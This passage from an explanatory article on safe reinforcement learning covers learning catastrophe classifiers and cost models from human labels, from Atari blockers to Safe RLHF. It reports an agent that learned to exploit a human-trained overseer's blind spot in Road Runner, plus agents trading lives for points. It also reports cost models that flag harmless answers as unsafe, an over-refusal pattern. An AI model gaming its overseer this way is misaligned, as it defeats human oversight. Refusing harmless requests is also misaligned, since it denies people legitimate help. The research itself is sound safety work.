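Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers chose an outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe. Without oversight, the systems caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

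| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Dying on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 without oversight |

The Pong Blocker also worked on systems it had not seen in training, including one that had been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The classifier seems to have learned the right rule for a catastrophe this simple.

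A player can avert each of the three catastrophes at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. The warehouse robot moving at 3 metres per second has the same problem, because it can no longer stop for a worker 1.5 metres away.

Road Runner was harder because a player can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented most deaths for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. The Blocker did not intervene, presumably because that part of the screen looked unlike its training examples. The death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

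Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames, then retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames. The system was in effect searching at random for the classifier's mistakes, and training reinforced any it found that earned points.

### Why the penalty alone did not work

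For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained systems that received large penalties for catastrophes but could still cause them after human oversight ended. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the highest score the system could get, so no gain in score could make up for a catastrophe. In Space Invaders, the algorithm capped all rewards and penalties at the same size, which ruled out a penalty that large. These systems caused far fewer catastrophes than systems without oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games.

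There were two plausible explanations. The policy sampled its actions from learned probabilities, so it might occasionally draw a bad one, or continued training might be overwriting what the network had learned about catastrophes. To test these explanations, the researchers counted how many catastrophes the Pong system supervised by the Blocker attempted per episode, with randomness and learning switched on or off.

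| | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of action | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness while learning continued led to more attempts at catastrophic actions. Switching off learning reduced the attempts with or without randomness, which suggests that the system had been forgetting to avoid them. While it was still learning, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3, even after it had mastered the game. A system that avoids catastrophes stops generating examples of them, and later updates to the network can then undo what it learned.

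*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) had already described this problem and proposed a separate danger model. This model needs very little human labelling, because a person only has to recognise a catastrophe after it happens. The algorithm then labels the $k$ states before the catastrophe as dangerous and the earlier states of the episode as safe. It stores the two kinds separately and trains the danger model on equal numbers of each. Since catastrophes are rare, it can keep all the dangerous states, so the danger model doesn't forget them.

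The danger model's output $F(s)$, between 0 and 1, then lowers the value of actions that lead towards danger. The main network is a deep Q-network, which estimates the total future reward $Q(s,a)$ of each action. Its training target becomes

$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a') - \beta F(s_{t+1}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Performance depends heavily on $k$. Lipton and colleagues first used a small $k$ in a game about balancing a pole on a cart. In the unsuccessful runs, the danger model detected danger exactly five moves before the pole fell, too late to recover. When they raised $k$ to 20, the system did far better than an ordinary Q-network.

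The danger model raised the score in all three Atari games, where every lost life counted as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, it also reduced the number of catastrophes. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the catastrophe rate stayed about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the system may have learned to give up lives when doing so earned more points.

They also proved that the penalty reduces reward only slightly under certain conditions. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the danger model is accurate, and the best policy spends at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its time in danger states. Then the best policy under the penalty loses at most $\beta\varepsilon$ in average reward per step. The same inequality implies that this policy also spends at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its time in danger states. If trading lives for points is the best strategy in Seaquest, $\varepsilon$ is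 not small and the guarantee is weak.

A second theorem applies to a danger model learned from $N$ examples. The reward lost through the model's errors shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$, provided the examples come from the states the policy visits. Those states can change as the policy improves, and an appendix adds an error term for this. In Road Runner, such a change caused the Blocker to fail.

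### What the labels cost

Saunders and colleagues give a simple formula for the labelling time. A person needs $t$ seconds per observation, and the classifier needs $N$ examples of catastrophes. If only one observation in $m$ is a catastrophe, the person has to look at $mN$ observations to find them, so the total time is

$$L = t \times m \times N.$$

In Pong, $t$ was 0.8 seconds, $m$ was 166 and $N$ was 120. That comes to 15,936 seconds, or a little over four hours. The ratio was this low only because an untrained system keeps trying to enter the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames the system had learned to avoid it, and $m$ rose to around 100,000. Had the researchers started with a system that was already this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken

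$$0.8 \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9{,}600{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 110 days without a break. For somebody working eight hours a day it is more than 330 working days, all to teach a classifier that one strip of the screen is off limits. So the safer a system already is, the more expensive it becomes to label its remaining catastrophes.

The warehouse robot strikes somebody once every 500 shifts, so collecting 120 examples would take 60,000 shifts. A fleet of 100 robots working three shifts a day would need 200 days, and each example would involve an injury unless an overseer stepped in first.

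Even at 0.1 seconds per observation, which Saunders and colleagues consider the limit for a human, the careful Pong system would need two weeks of labelling. More promising ways to shorten labelling are to reduce $N$ in the formula, with classifiers that learn from fewer examples, or $m$, by deliberately seeking out catastrophes.

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, changed how the system explores while the person is watching. Their system learned to predict the results of its actions and used those predictions to plan, which gave the overseer a more useful mix of situations to label. In a small island game where falling into the water was the catastrophe, 1,000 labelled steps produced a classifier with 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 78 per cent for the usual method. The classifier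 caught every catastrophic action in the test data, but this did not carry over to new behaviour. The system still went into the water 22 times during training, compared with 157 times with the usual method.

### Why most alarms are false

Rarity also makes a good classifier look bad. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is catastrophic, and the classifier detects 99 per cent of catastrophic frames and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of safe ones. A million frames contain 100 catastrophes, of which it flags 99. They also contain 999,900 safe frames, of which it flags 9,999. The share of flags that are real is

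$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.0098,$$

or about 1 per cent. For half of the flags to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. Overall accuracy hides the problem completely, since a classifier that never flags anything is 99.99 per cent accurate.

How much this matters depends on how the flags are used. A blocker with these error rates blocks about ten safe actions in a 1,000-step shift, which may be tolerable if the substitute action is to slow down briefly.

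The same errors do much more harm in a constraint. If each flagged step adds 1 to the cost, the measured cost is about 10.1 per shift, while the true number of catastrophic steps is 0.1. A policy that exactly meets a budget of 0.1 therefore appears to exceed it a hundredfold. Raising the budget to 10.1 would make the policy acceptable again. But once the policy learned to avoid the false alarms, it could cause about ten real catastrophes per shift without exceeding the budget.

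Training a classifier on equal numbers of safe and dangerous examples, as Lipton and colleagues did, produces scores calibrated for a world where half of all states are dangerous. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a probability of only about 1 per cent. The classifier can still rank states correctly, but its scores need correcting before they can be read as probabilities.

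The base rate depends on how broadly the designers define harm. Farooq et al. (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, combined three datasets recorded on real robots and found that 4.06 per cent of the samples were unsafe. They used sensor readings to label a sample unsafe if there was contact or if the distance fell below a limit, which was between 0.35 and 0.6 metres depending on the dataset. At that base rate, about 81 per cent of the flags raised by the classifier above would be correct. Labelling near misses gives the classifier far more positive examples than labelling injuries, but the cost model then measures closeness rather than harm.

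### People miss rare events too

So far the labels have been correct. But psychologists have found that people searching for rare things often miss them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which cutting the share of images with a target from 50 to 1 per cent raised the share of missed targets from 7 to 30 per cent. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect is hard to remove and that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also prone to it.

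If a labeller misses 30 per cent of catastrophes, a classifier that imitates the labels perfectly will miss them too. A test against other labels from the same person would show no misses, because those labels contain the same mistakes.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people remained about as good at telling them from non-targets but demanded more evidence before reporting one, the human equivalent of a threshold $\tau$ that has moved too high. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed the misses mainly to lapses of attention. The explanations suggest different remedies, since shorter sessions may reduce mind wandering but need not change how much evidence a person demands.

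Feedback makes the shift larger. When people learn after each image whether they were right, they are reminded that "nothing there" is nearly always the correct answer. People labelling robot footage rarely get such feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate the problem. In some classification tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and start counting borderline cases as targets. Caruso and colleagues also warn that smaller studies reported larger effects, and few of the experiments used targets as rare as real catastrophes.

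One remedy is to change what the labellers see. Caruso and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people became readier to report targets after short blocks that had many targets and gave feedback on each answer. A labelling team could similarly mix staged accidents into ordinary footage.

### Asking only where the answer is unknown

Having a person watch every frame wastes effort when most labels are predictable. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) introduces SABRE, an algorithm that requests a label only when earlier labels don't already determine it. It makes these requests between episodes, so nobody has to watch in real time.

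Suppose the true rule is a maximum safe speed near people. The robot has learned that 0.3 metres per second is safe and 1.1 is not, so the limit lies between them. Until it has more labels, the robot keeps to 0.3 or below. A label for 0.7 would halve the uncertain range, and a few more would give a close estimate of the limit.

SABRE applies this idea to any set of candidate safety rules. It keeps the rules consistent with every label so far, and allows a policy only if its actions are safe under all the remaining rules. It trains allowed policies to reach states on which the remaining rules disagree, then requests labels for those states. Each batch of labels eliminates some rules and usually allows more policies. Finally, SABRE trains for the real reward, still using only policies that are certain to be safe.

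SABRE is guaranteed never to take an unsafe action, even during training. With high probability, its final policy also earns nearly as much reward as the best safe policy. The number of labels grows roughly as $H^2 \log(1/\epsilon)$, and the number of episodes grows at least as fast as $H^4/\epsilon$, where $H$ is the length of an episode and $\epsilon$ is the tolerated shortfall in reward. Reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies $1/\epsilon$ by 100 but $\log(1/\epsilon)$ only by three. In a small simulated test with five-step episodes, SABRE requested labels for about 0.2 per cent of the state-action pairs it encountered, took no unsafe actions and earned close to the best possible reward.

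The theorem needs four assumptions, in addition to a labeller who is always right:

- The underlying training algorithm can find a near-optimal policy for any reward while using only the permitted policies.
- The true safety rule is among the candidates, and the designers know at least one policy that is always safe.
- A limited number of policies is enough to cover the states that safe policies visit.
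- As the candidate rules get closer to the true one, the set of states they disagree on shrinks at a matching rate.

Safety depends mainly on the second assumption, which Bennett and colleagues call a major limitation. Suppose the safe speed also depends on the robot's load, but all the candidate rules ignore load. If labels from an empty robot show that 0.7 metres per second is safe, all the remaining rules will classify that speed as safe for a loaded robot too. SABRE will therefore never request a label for that case, even though a loaded robot takes much longer to stop. A single wrong label can do similar damage by eliminating the true rule. A policy that is always safe may also be hard to find, since even standing still is unsafe if the robot is blocking a fire exit.

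*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) has a weaker requirement, which is that a mentor shows the system what to do when asked. The goal is for the system to become almost as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often. The mentor can be imperfect, but the standard for the system's safety then includes the mentor's mistakes.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

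Several recent methods use a world model to reduce the number of labels people must provide. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), the world model compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and a classifier learns from labelled images which latent states are failures. The method then uses the world model's predictions to identify which earlier states lead to failure. People only have to label the failures themselves, and nobody has to choose how many steps before a failure count as dangerous, as Lipton and colleagues did. However, the quality of the predictions depends on the training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) addresses cases in which the data contain no examples of the robot entering the failure region.

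More labels also cannot help if the compression discards the detail that distinguishes safe from dangerous examples. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) groups similar latent states and actions into cells and measures the fraction of safe examples that fall in the same cell as a dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least that fraction of safe actions to block every labelled danger. In a simulated navigation task, a separate image encoder trained only on safety labels best separated safe from dangerous examples, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions. Designers can also use held-out labelled hazards to set the filter's threshold so that its average miss rate stays below a chosen level, provided that future hazards resemble the held-out ones.

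Other researchers generate the rare examples artificially. *FailureGen* (2026) uses world models to generate videos of robot failures. The labels describe what each video shows, which may differ from the failure the researchers requested, and human reviewers check the results. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) built a set of 5,000 simulated trajectories for *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, and 88.6 per cent of them contain a safety violation. Collections like these reduce $m$ in the labelling formula almost to 1, but a classifier trained on them still has to work where catastrophes are rare.

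Disagreement between labellers still limits direct labelling. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five people compared a driving program's planned path with an expert's in 151 difficult scenes and decided whether the program's path added any threat. Three of the labellers were researchers on the project, and their labels overlapped by 79 per cent once unsure answers were set aside. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The other two were less consistent, partly because they found it hard to picture the motion from lines drawn on an image. Even people who know the definition well can disagree about a substantial share of hard cases, and a classifier that imitates them has no single right answer to learn in those cases.

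Labellers also need a rule for deciding when danger begins. For *PaSBench-Video* (2026), a test of safety warnings, annotators marked the frame in which a risk starts, and chose a later frame if they were unsure. This avoids penalising systems for reasonable warnings, which an early mark would do. If the same labels were used to train a cost function, they would tend to mark danger late, leaving the robot less time to brake.

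Researchers still use human interventions as labels, and recent work depends less on those labels being complete. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained systems to avoid triggering an emergency stop. In a simulated moon landing, the overseer stopped only descents that were too fast near the ground, and a system trained only to avoid stops stayed away from the ground. It learned to land when training also kept it close to an earlier policy that contained some information about the task. The method tolerated delayed, missing and false stops, although all the overseers were simulated. In constrained reinforcement learning, the reward supplies the missing information about the task, but the stops still have to cover every kind of harm that matters.

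*UniIntervene++* (2026) goes further than the Blocker by training an agent to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to hand back control. The agent keeps learning alongside the policy, and a person can still take over as a last resort. A single label can also cover many states. In *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), 200 verdicts on whole trajectories provided rough labels for about 200,000 states.

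## Can a cost be learned from judgements of whole trajectories?

A supervisor can watch a recording of a robot's 1,000-step shift and give it one label, safe or unsafe, instead of labelling every step. But training needs a cost for each step, so the cost model has to identify which steps made a shift unsafe. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Any step in an unsafe shift could be responsible, so solving the problem requires labels for many shifts. These labels can identify the harmful steps as long as harmful steps occur only in unsafe shifts and harmless steps occur in both kinds.

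### From an unsafe shift to an unsafe step

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) uses this idea in an algorithm called Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). Between rounds of training, an evaluator sees a whole trajectory and labels it segment by segment. A segment counts as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. The designers choose the segment length, which can be the whole episode, and they already know the budget. Each step has a cost of 0 or 1.

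Let $p(s,a)$ be the estimated probability that a step is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so

$$P(\text{segment is safe}) = \prod_t p(s_t,a_t).$$

Choosing $p$ to make the evaluator's labels as likely as possible works poorly for long segments. The predicted probability that a segment is safe is the product of $p$ over its steps, which is almost zero when there are many steps. Even if $p$ is 0.99 at every step, the product over 1,000 steps is about 0.00004. The model then already assigns a probability of almost 1 to an "unsafe" label, so training on that label hardly changes the estimate for any particular step.

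Chirra and colleagues therefore replace the probability that a segment is unsafe, $1 - \prod_t p$, with $\prod_t (1-p)$. With $y=1$ for a safe segment and $y=0$ for an unsafe one, the loss becomes a sum over single steps:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\, y \sum_t \log p(s_t,a_t) + (1-y) \sum_t \log\big(1-p(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

In effect, every step gets the label of its segment, and learning the cost becomes ordinary classification with noisy labels. Unsafe steps are always labelled correctly, but a safe step is labelled unsafe whenever its segment also contains an unsafe one. With enough data, the best estimate for a step is the share of its appearances that fall in safe segments, and its cost is 1 if that share is below one half.

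Suppose a supervisor labels 100 of the warehouse robot's shifts and marks 20 as unsafe because the robot touched somebody. The robot visits its charging dock once in every shift, so the dock has a share of 0.8 and a cost of 0. Contact with a person occurs only in unsafe shifts, so it has a share of 0 and a cost of 1. Now suppose the robot took a blind corner in 16 shifts, 12 of them unsafe. The corner has a share of 0.25, so its cost is also 1, even though the robot can turn it without touching anybody. This false alarm may be useful, because the robot incurs the cost before any contact.

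Chirra and colleagues proved that the method's learned cost is never below the true cost on average, so a policy that meets the budget under the learned cost also meets it under the true one. The proof requires correct labels and feedback on every state. Some wrong labels would do no harm, because the cost depends on the majority label. If a supervisor overlooks 30 per cent of strikes at random, 70 per cent of contacts are still labelled "unsafe" and contact still has a cost of 1. But if the supervisor regularly overlooks one kind of strike, such as a light bump from behind, that kind gets a cost of 0.

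The size of the bias depends on how common unsafe segments are. If only one shift in 500 is unsafe, ordinary places appear almost entirely in safe shifts and the model rarely flags them. If nearly every shift is unsafe, the model flags nearly everything. Chirra and colleagues had the second problem in a driving simulator, where an untrained policy was so dangerous that every long segment would have been unsafe. They used one-step segments there, and also in Safety-Gymnasium's Goal and Push tasks, where the robot touches small obstacles only briefly, so on the hardest tasks they were labelling single states.

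For the other tasks, one label covered the whole episode. A simulated walking robot earned a return (total reward) of 2,783 with a speed violation in 0.05 per cent of steps, compared with a return of 2,947 for the best run of a standard algorithm with the true cost. In a task where a small car drives in circles within a boundary, the return was 9.4, compared with 14.3 for the standard algorithm. Raising the budget to offset the upward bias in the estimated cost improved that result, but the guarantee then holds only if the increase is no larger than the bias, which nobody knows in advance. A script produced all the labels from the true cost.

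RLSF also chooses which trajectories to show the evaluator. It converts each state into a short code, which similar states usually share, and counts a state as new if its code has not yet appeared in the labelled data. A trajectory goes to the evaluator if it contains at least a set number of new states. Requests become rarer during training because the policy reaches fewer new states. With about 1,950 requests on average, this method worked better than choosing trajectories at random or by the model's uncertainty with 2,000 requests. However, novelty is not a measure of danger. If a robot hits somebody on a familiar route, the collision may add only two or three new states, which may be too few for the trajectory to go to the evaluator.

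The learned cost can also transfer to another robot. Chirra and colleagues trained a four-legged robot using a cost learned with a simpler one, which can only turn and move forwards or backwards. They removed the inputs that describe the robot's own body. On the Goal task, with a budget of 40, the four-legged robot reached a true cost of 37.3 and a return of 1.20, compared with 40.9 and 1.45 when trained with the true cost.

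### When nobody knows the budget

People often can't state a budget either. A supervisor may accept one scuffed shelf in a shift and object to five without having a number in mind. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) assumes that the learner gets only a label for each trajectory, safe or unsafe. A trajectory is safe if its total cost is within a limit, but the learner knows neither the costs nor the limit.

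One approach is to learn both numbers together. With $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns any number into a probability, the model is

$$P(\text{trajectory is safe}) = \sigma\big(\hat d - \hat C\big).$$

The labels depend only on the difference, so they can't determine the two numbers separately. A budget of 5 and a total cost of 3 fit as well as a budget of 105 and a total cost of 103. Low and Kumar keep this model as a baseline and propose one that avoids the ambiguity by tracking the probability that the trajectory is still safe after each step. The safety credit of step $t$ is the factor by which that probability changes:

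$$q_t = \frac{P(\text{safe up to step } t)}{P(\text{safe up to step } t-1)}, \qquad P(\text{trajectory is safe}) = \prod_t q_t.$$

If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.76 when the robot squeezes past a worker, that step gets a credit of 0.76/0.95 = 0.8. A harmless step gets a credit of 1. The same scuff can get a different credit early and late in the shift because the credit depends on how much of the hidden budget is left.

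To use these credits in a standard algorithm, Low and Kumar take logarithms. The cost of a step becomes $-\log q_t$, which is 0.22 for the squeeze, and the constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t -\log q_t\Big] \le -\log d.$$

Here $d$ is the share of trajectories that must be safe. They set it to 0.9, which gives a budget of about 0.105. Because the average is of logarithms, the constraint is stricter than it looks. If the model is certain that 99 trajectories are safe and gives the hundredth a 0.001 per cent chance, that one trajectory costs 11.5. The average is then 0.115, over the budget, although 99 per cent of the trajectories are safe. (Low and Kumar also discount the costs in training, which loosens the constraint again, so strictly speaking it no longer guarantees the 90 per cent.)

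A safe share of 90 per cent would be far too low for a robot that works near people. At 99.9 per cent the budget shrinks to 0.001, and the estimates have to be extremely accurate. A model that gave every harmless shift a 99.8 per cent chance of being safe would put the robot over budget. Low and Kumar report performance close to that of an algorithm with the true costs and budgets, again using labels from a script. They also assume that no later step can make a trajectory safer. This holds for injuries but not for harm the robot can repair, such as a pallet blocking the fire exit, if the robot moves it before anybody needs to get out.

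### Doing without a cost model

Small errors at each step can add up to a large error over a trajectory. If the cost model is wrong by 0.001 at each step, always in the same direction, the error over 1,000 steps is 1, ten times the warehouse robot's budget of 0.1. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) avoids this by training the policy directly on people's feedback about a fixed set of recorded segments. People judge which segment in each pair does the task better and mark each segment as safe or unsafe.

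The method scores a segment by how much more likely its actions are under the new policy $\pi$ than under a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\psi(\text{segment}) = \beta \sum_t \gamma^t \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale. Training pushes the scores of safe segments above the average and those of unsafe segments below it. This becomes a constraint, and a Lagrange multiplier balances it against the preferences about the task. Gong and colleagues tested the method with both simulated and real human feedback. They report that it beat other methods that learn from feedback, and even methods that had the true reward and cost. That last result suggests that some of the gain comes from the simpler training and not from better information about harm.

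Credit assignment is still a problem. An "unsafe" label lowers the probability of every action in the segment, including the harmless ones, and only other segments can correct this. The designers also get no cost function that they can inspect, reuse on another robot or combine with a stricter budget.

### Why a ranking does not fix the level

People may find it easier to compare two trajectories than to judge one. The usual way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing one item over another depends on the difference between their scores. For costs, the probability that a person judges trajectory $\tau_1$ safer than $\tau_2$ is

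$$P(\tau_1 \text{ is safer than } \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\hat C(\tau_2) - \hat C(\tau_1)\big).$$

If two trajectories have costs of 1 and 3, the person picks the lower-cost one with probability $\sigma(2)$, about 88 per cent. Training adjusts $\hat C$ to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

The formula depends only on differences between costs, so three shifts with costs of 0, 1 and 3 lead to exactly the same predictions as three shifts with costs of 10, 11 and 13. With a budget of 2, however, two of the shifts pass in the first case and none in the second. The absolute level therefore matters when a cost is compared with a budget, though it doesn't matter for a reward, because adding 10 to the reward of every trajectory leaves the best policy the same.

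Even perfectly consistent answers don't determine the size of the gaps between costs. If everyone always says that a strike is worse than a scuff and a scuff is worse than nothing, costs of 0 for nothing, 1 for a scuff and 3 for a strike fit the ranking, and so do 0, 1 and 100. The average cost is 1.3 in the first case and 34 in the second. Widening the gaps always improves the model's fit, so the learned costs depend on when training stops.

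### Harm comparisons for language models

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) fixed the level of the cost by adding a safe-or-unsafe label. The paper deals with language models, which are commonly fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare responses, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the language model is trained to score well on the reward model. Here a trajectory is one response to a prompt.

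A single comparison mixes two questions. If somebody asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal, but the refusal is safer. Dai and colleagues therefore asked their annotators to rank responses separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The annotators also marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harm rankings and the labels trained a cost model with the loss

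$$L = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat C(y_1) - \hat C(y_2)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_1 \hat C(y_1)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_2 \hat C(y_2)\big)\Big],$$

where $y_1$ is the more harmful response of the pair, and $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful response and $-1$ for a harmless one. The last two terms are comparisons as well. Each one compares a response with an imaginary one that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Harmful responses should then have positive costs and harmless ones negative costs.

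Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues found this too hard to enforce and limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable margin. Since costs can be negative, very safe responses can offset harmful ones. Without a margin, nine refusals at $-2$ each offset one response at $+18$. Later high-confidence variants of the method make this constraint more cautious.

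After three rounds of training, human annotators judged 2.45 per cent of responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, down from 53.08 per cent. Dai and colleagues also tried subtracting the cost from the reward with seven fixed weights, but none did as well as the adaptive multiplier. Harmlessness improved much less when they used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost. They argue that the comparisons give the policy a direction to improve in, while the labels indicate when it is safe enough.

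Asking about helpfulness and safety separately also produced more consistent answers. Annotators agreed on 69.00 per cent of the helpfulness judgements and 66.53 per cent of the safety judgements, compared with 61.65 per cent when they gave one overall preference. The improvement is modest, since random choices between two answers would agree half the time. On balanced data from all three rounds, the cost model ranked 70.44 per cent of pairs correctly and correctly classified 85.83 per cent of responses as safe or unsafe. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a later dataset, records the two preferences separately, and language models trained on both were more helpful and less harmful.

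### Harmless answers with alarming words

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that this cost model reacts to words more than to meaning. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response suggests calling a locksmith or waiting. The cost model scored this response as unsafe, at 0.80. A response that refused to help with stealing government data scored 0.70, presumably because it contained the words "dangerous" and "unethical".

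They trained a replacement cost model on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, with no comparisons. They then used both cost models to score 1,000 responses from a language model trained with Safe RLHF, and asked human experts to check the results.

| Cost model | Responses marked safe | Experts agreed | Experts disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| Replacement | 786 | 714 | 72 |

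The experts judged at least 714 of the responses safe, and the Safe RLHF model labelled only 86 of those as safe, a false alarm rate of at least 88 per cent. But the replacement missed more of the harmful responses. It marked 72 of them as safe, out of at most 286, so it missed at least a quarter. The Safe RLHF model missed 8 out of at least 72, or at most 11 per cent. It therefore isn't obvious that the replacement is a better cost function for catching catastrophes.

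The result is also hard to reconcile with the 86 per cent accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured. The prompts differ, and Pandit and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which any information that could help a malicious user counts as unsafe, whatever the actual user wants it for. Part of the problem may again be that the model's zero point is too low. If it still ranks responses sensibly, a higher threshold would remove many false alarms. The counts in this test aren't enough to tell this apart from a failure to understand the text.

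Pandit and colleagues blame the comparisons, which they argue can push a safe response's cost above zero. A safe response can lose a comparison with an even safer one, which raises its cost, and five responses yield ten comparisons but only five labels. This argument seems weaker than the experimental evidence. In the loss above, each label counts again in every comparison that includes its response, so adding comparisons doesn't reduce the labels' relative weight. The labels and comparisons also need not conflict. Costs of $-3$, $-2$ and $-1$ for three safe responses and $1$ and $2$ for two harmful ones satisfy every comparison and every label. A conflict requires either inconsistent answers, which are common with agreement at 67 per cent, or a model that can't represent the right costs.

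People preferred the language model trained with the replacement cost model in about 59 per cent of comparisons on harmlessness and 54 per cent on helpfulness. However, Pandit and colleagues had also swapped the adaptive multiplier for a fixed penalty, so the better cost model may not fully explain the preference.

### Meeting the learned budget and breaking the true one

A learned cost model can rank and label every trajectory correctly and still misjudge whether a policy is within budget, because a few catastrophic episodes can dominate the true average cost. Suppose the budget is 20, and of ten shifts, eight have a true cost of 5, one has a cost of 40 and one has a cost of 150. The average is 23, so the policy is over budget. A cost model in the style of Safe RLHF might give the eight safe shifts a cost of $-1$ each and the two unsafe ones $2$ and $3$. These costs agree with every ranking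 and label, but their average is $-0.3$, which is within the learned budget of zero.

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, found this underestimation in simulated robots. They call their remedy Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL). Its main addition is a "dead zone" of width $\delta$ above the safety threshold. For an unsafe trajectory, the label term in the loss changes from $-\log \sigma(\hat C)$ to

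$$-\log \sigma(\hat C - \delta).$$

An unsafe trajectory now needs a cost well above zero for the loss to be small. At $\hat C = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$, the upward push on the cost is 0.62 instead of 0.38. If this raised the costs of the two unsafe shifts in the example to 4 and 5, the average would be 0.1 and the policy would correctly count as over budget. Another loss term encourages costs to vary between trajectories, which gives the policy a clearer signal. During policy training, the method adjusts $\delta$ so that the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the share in a small batch of new labels.

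Li and colleagues compared four ways of getting the cost, each with the same kind of constrained algorithm. The table gives the true cost of the final policies, with returns in brackets. The "comparison model" is the Safe RLHF cost model adapted to robots.

| Task and budget | True cost function | Comparison model | RLSF | PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.7 (23.5) | 27.0 (24.3) | 8.2 (5.8) | 18.5 (23.4) |
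| Push, 35 | 36.2 (4.8) | 41.9 (4.1) | 20.1 (1.1) | 34.9 (3.2) |
| Button, 40 | 38.3 (9.0) | 50.8 (9.0) | 4.3 (−2.0) | 37.5 (8.7) |

On Goal, the policy trained with the comparison model had a learned cost of 0.12, close to the learned budget of zero, but its true cost was 35 per cent over the true budget. On Button, its true cost was 27 per cent over. Neither the training log nor classification accuracy would have revealed the problem. On Button, the comparison model classified 82 per cent of trajectories correctly and PbCRL 80 per cent, but of the two, only PbCRL stayed within the true budget.

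RLSF failed in the opposite direction, by overestimating the cost. On Goal its learned cost was 89.5 when the true cost was 8.2, so the policy gave up most of its reward to avoid harm that wasn't there. Li and colleagues attribute this to the use of long segments. When Chirra and colleagues labelled single steps on their version of the task, RLSF earned a return of 24.7 at a true cost of 35.1, against a budget of 40. The low figures in the table are therefore mainly evidence about how coarse the labels can be.

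A simpler remedy would be to keep the comparison model and lower the budget. Li and colleagues tried this on Goal with training budgets of 18, 15 and 10 instead of 20. The true cost fell, but the balance between reward and safety was worse than PbCRL's. Designers who learn the cost from people's judgements also could not know how far to lower the budget, because the true limit is only implicit in the labels.

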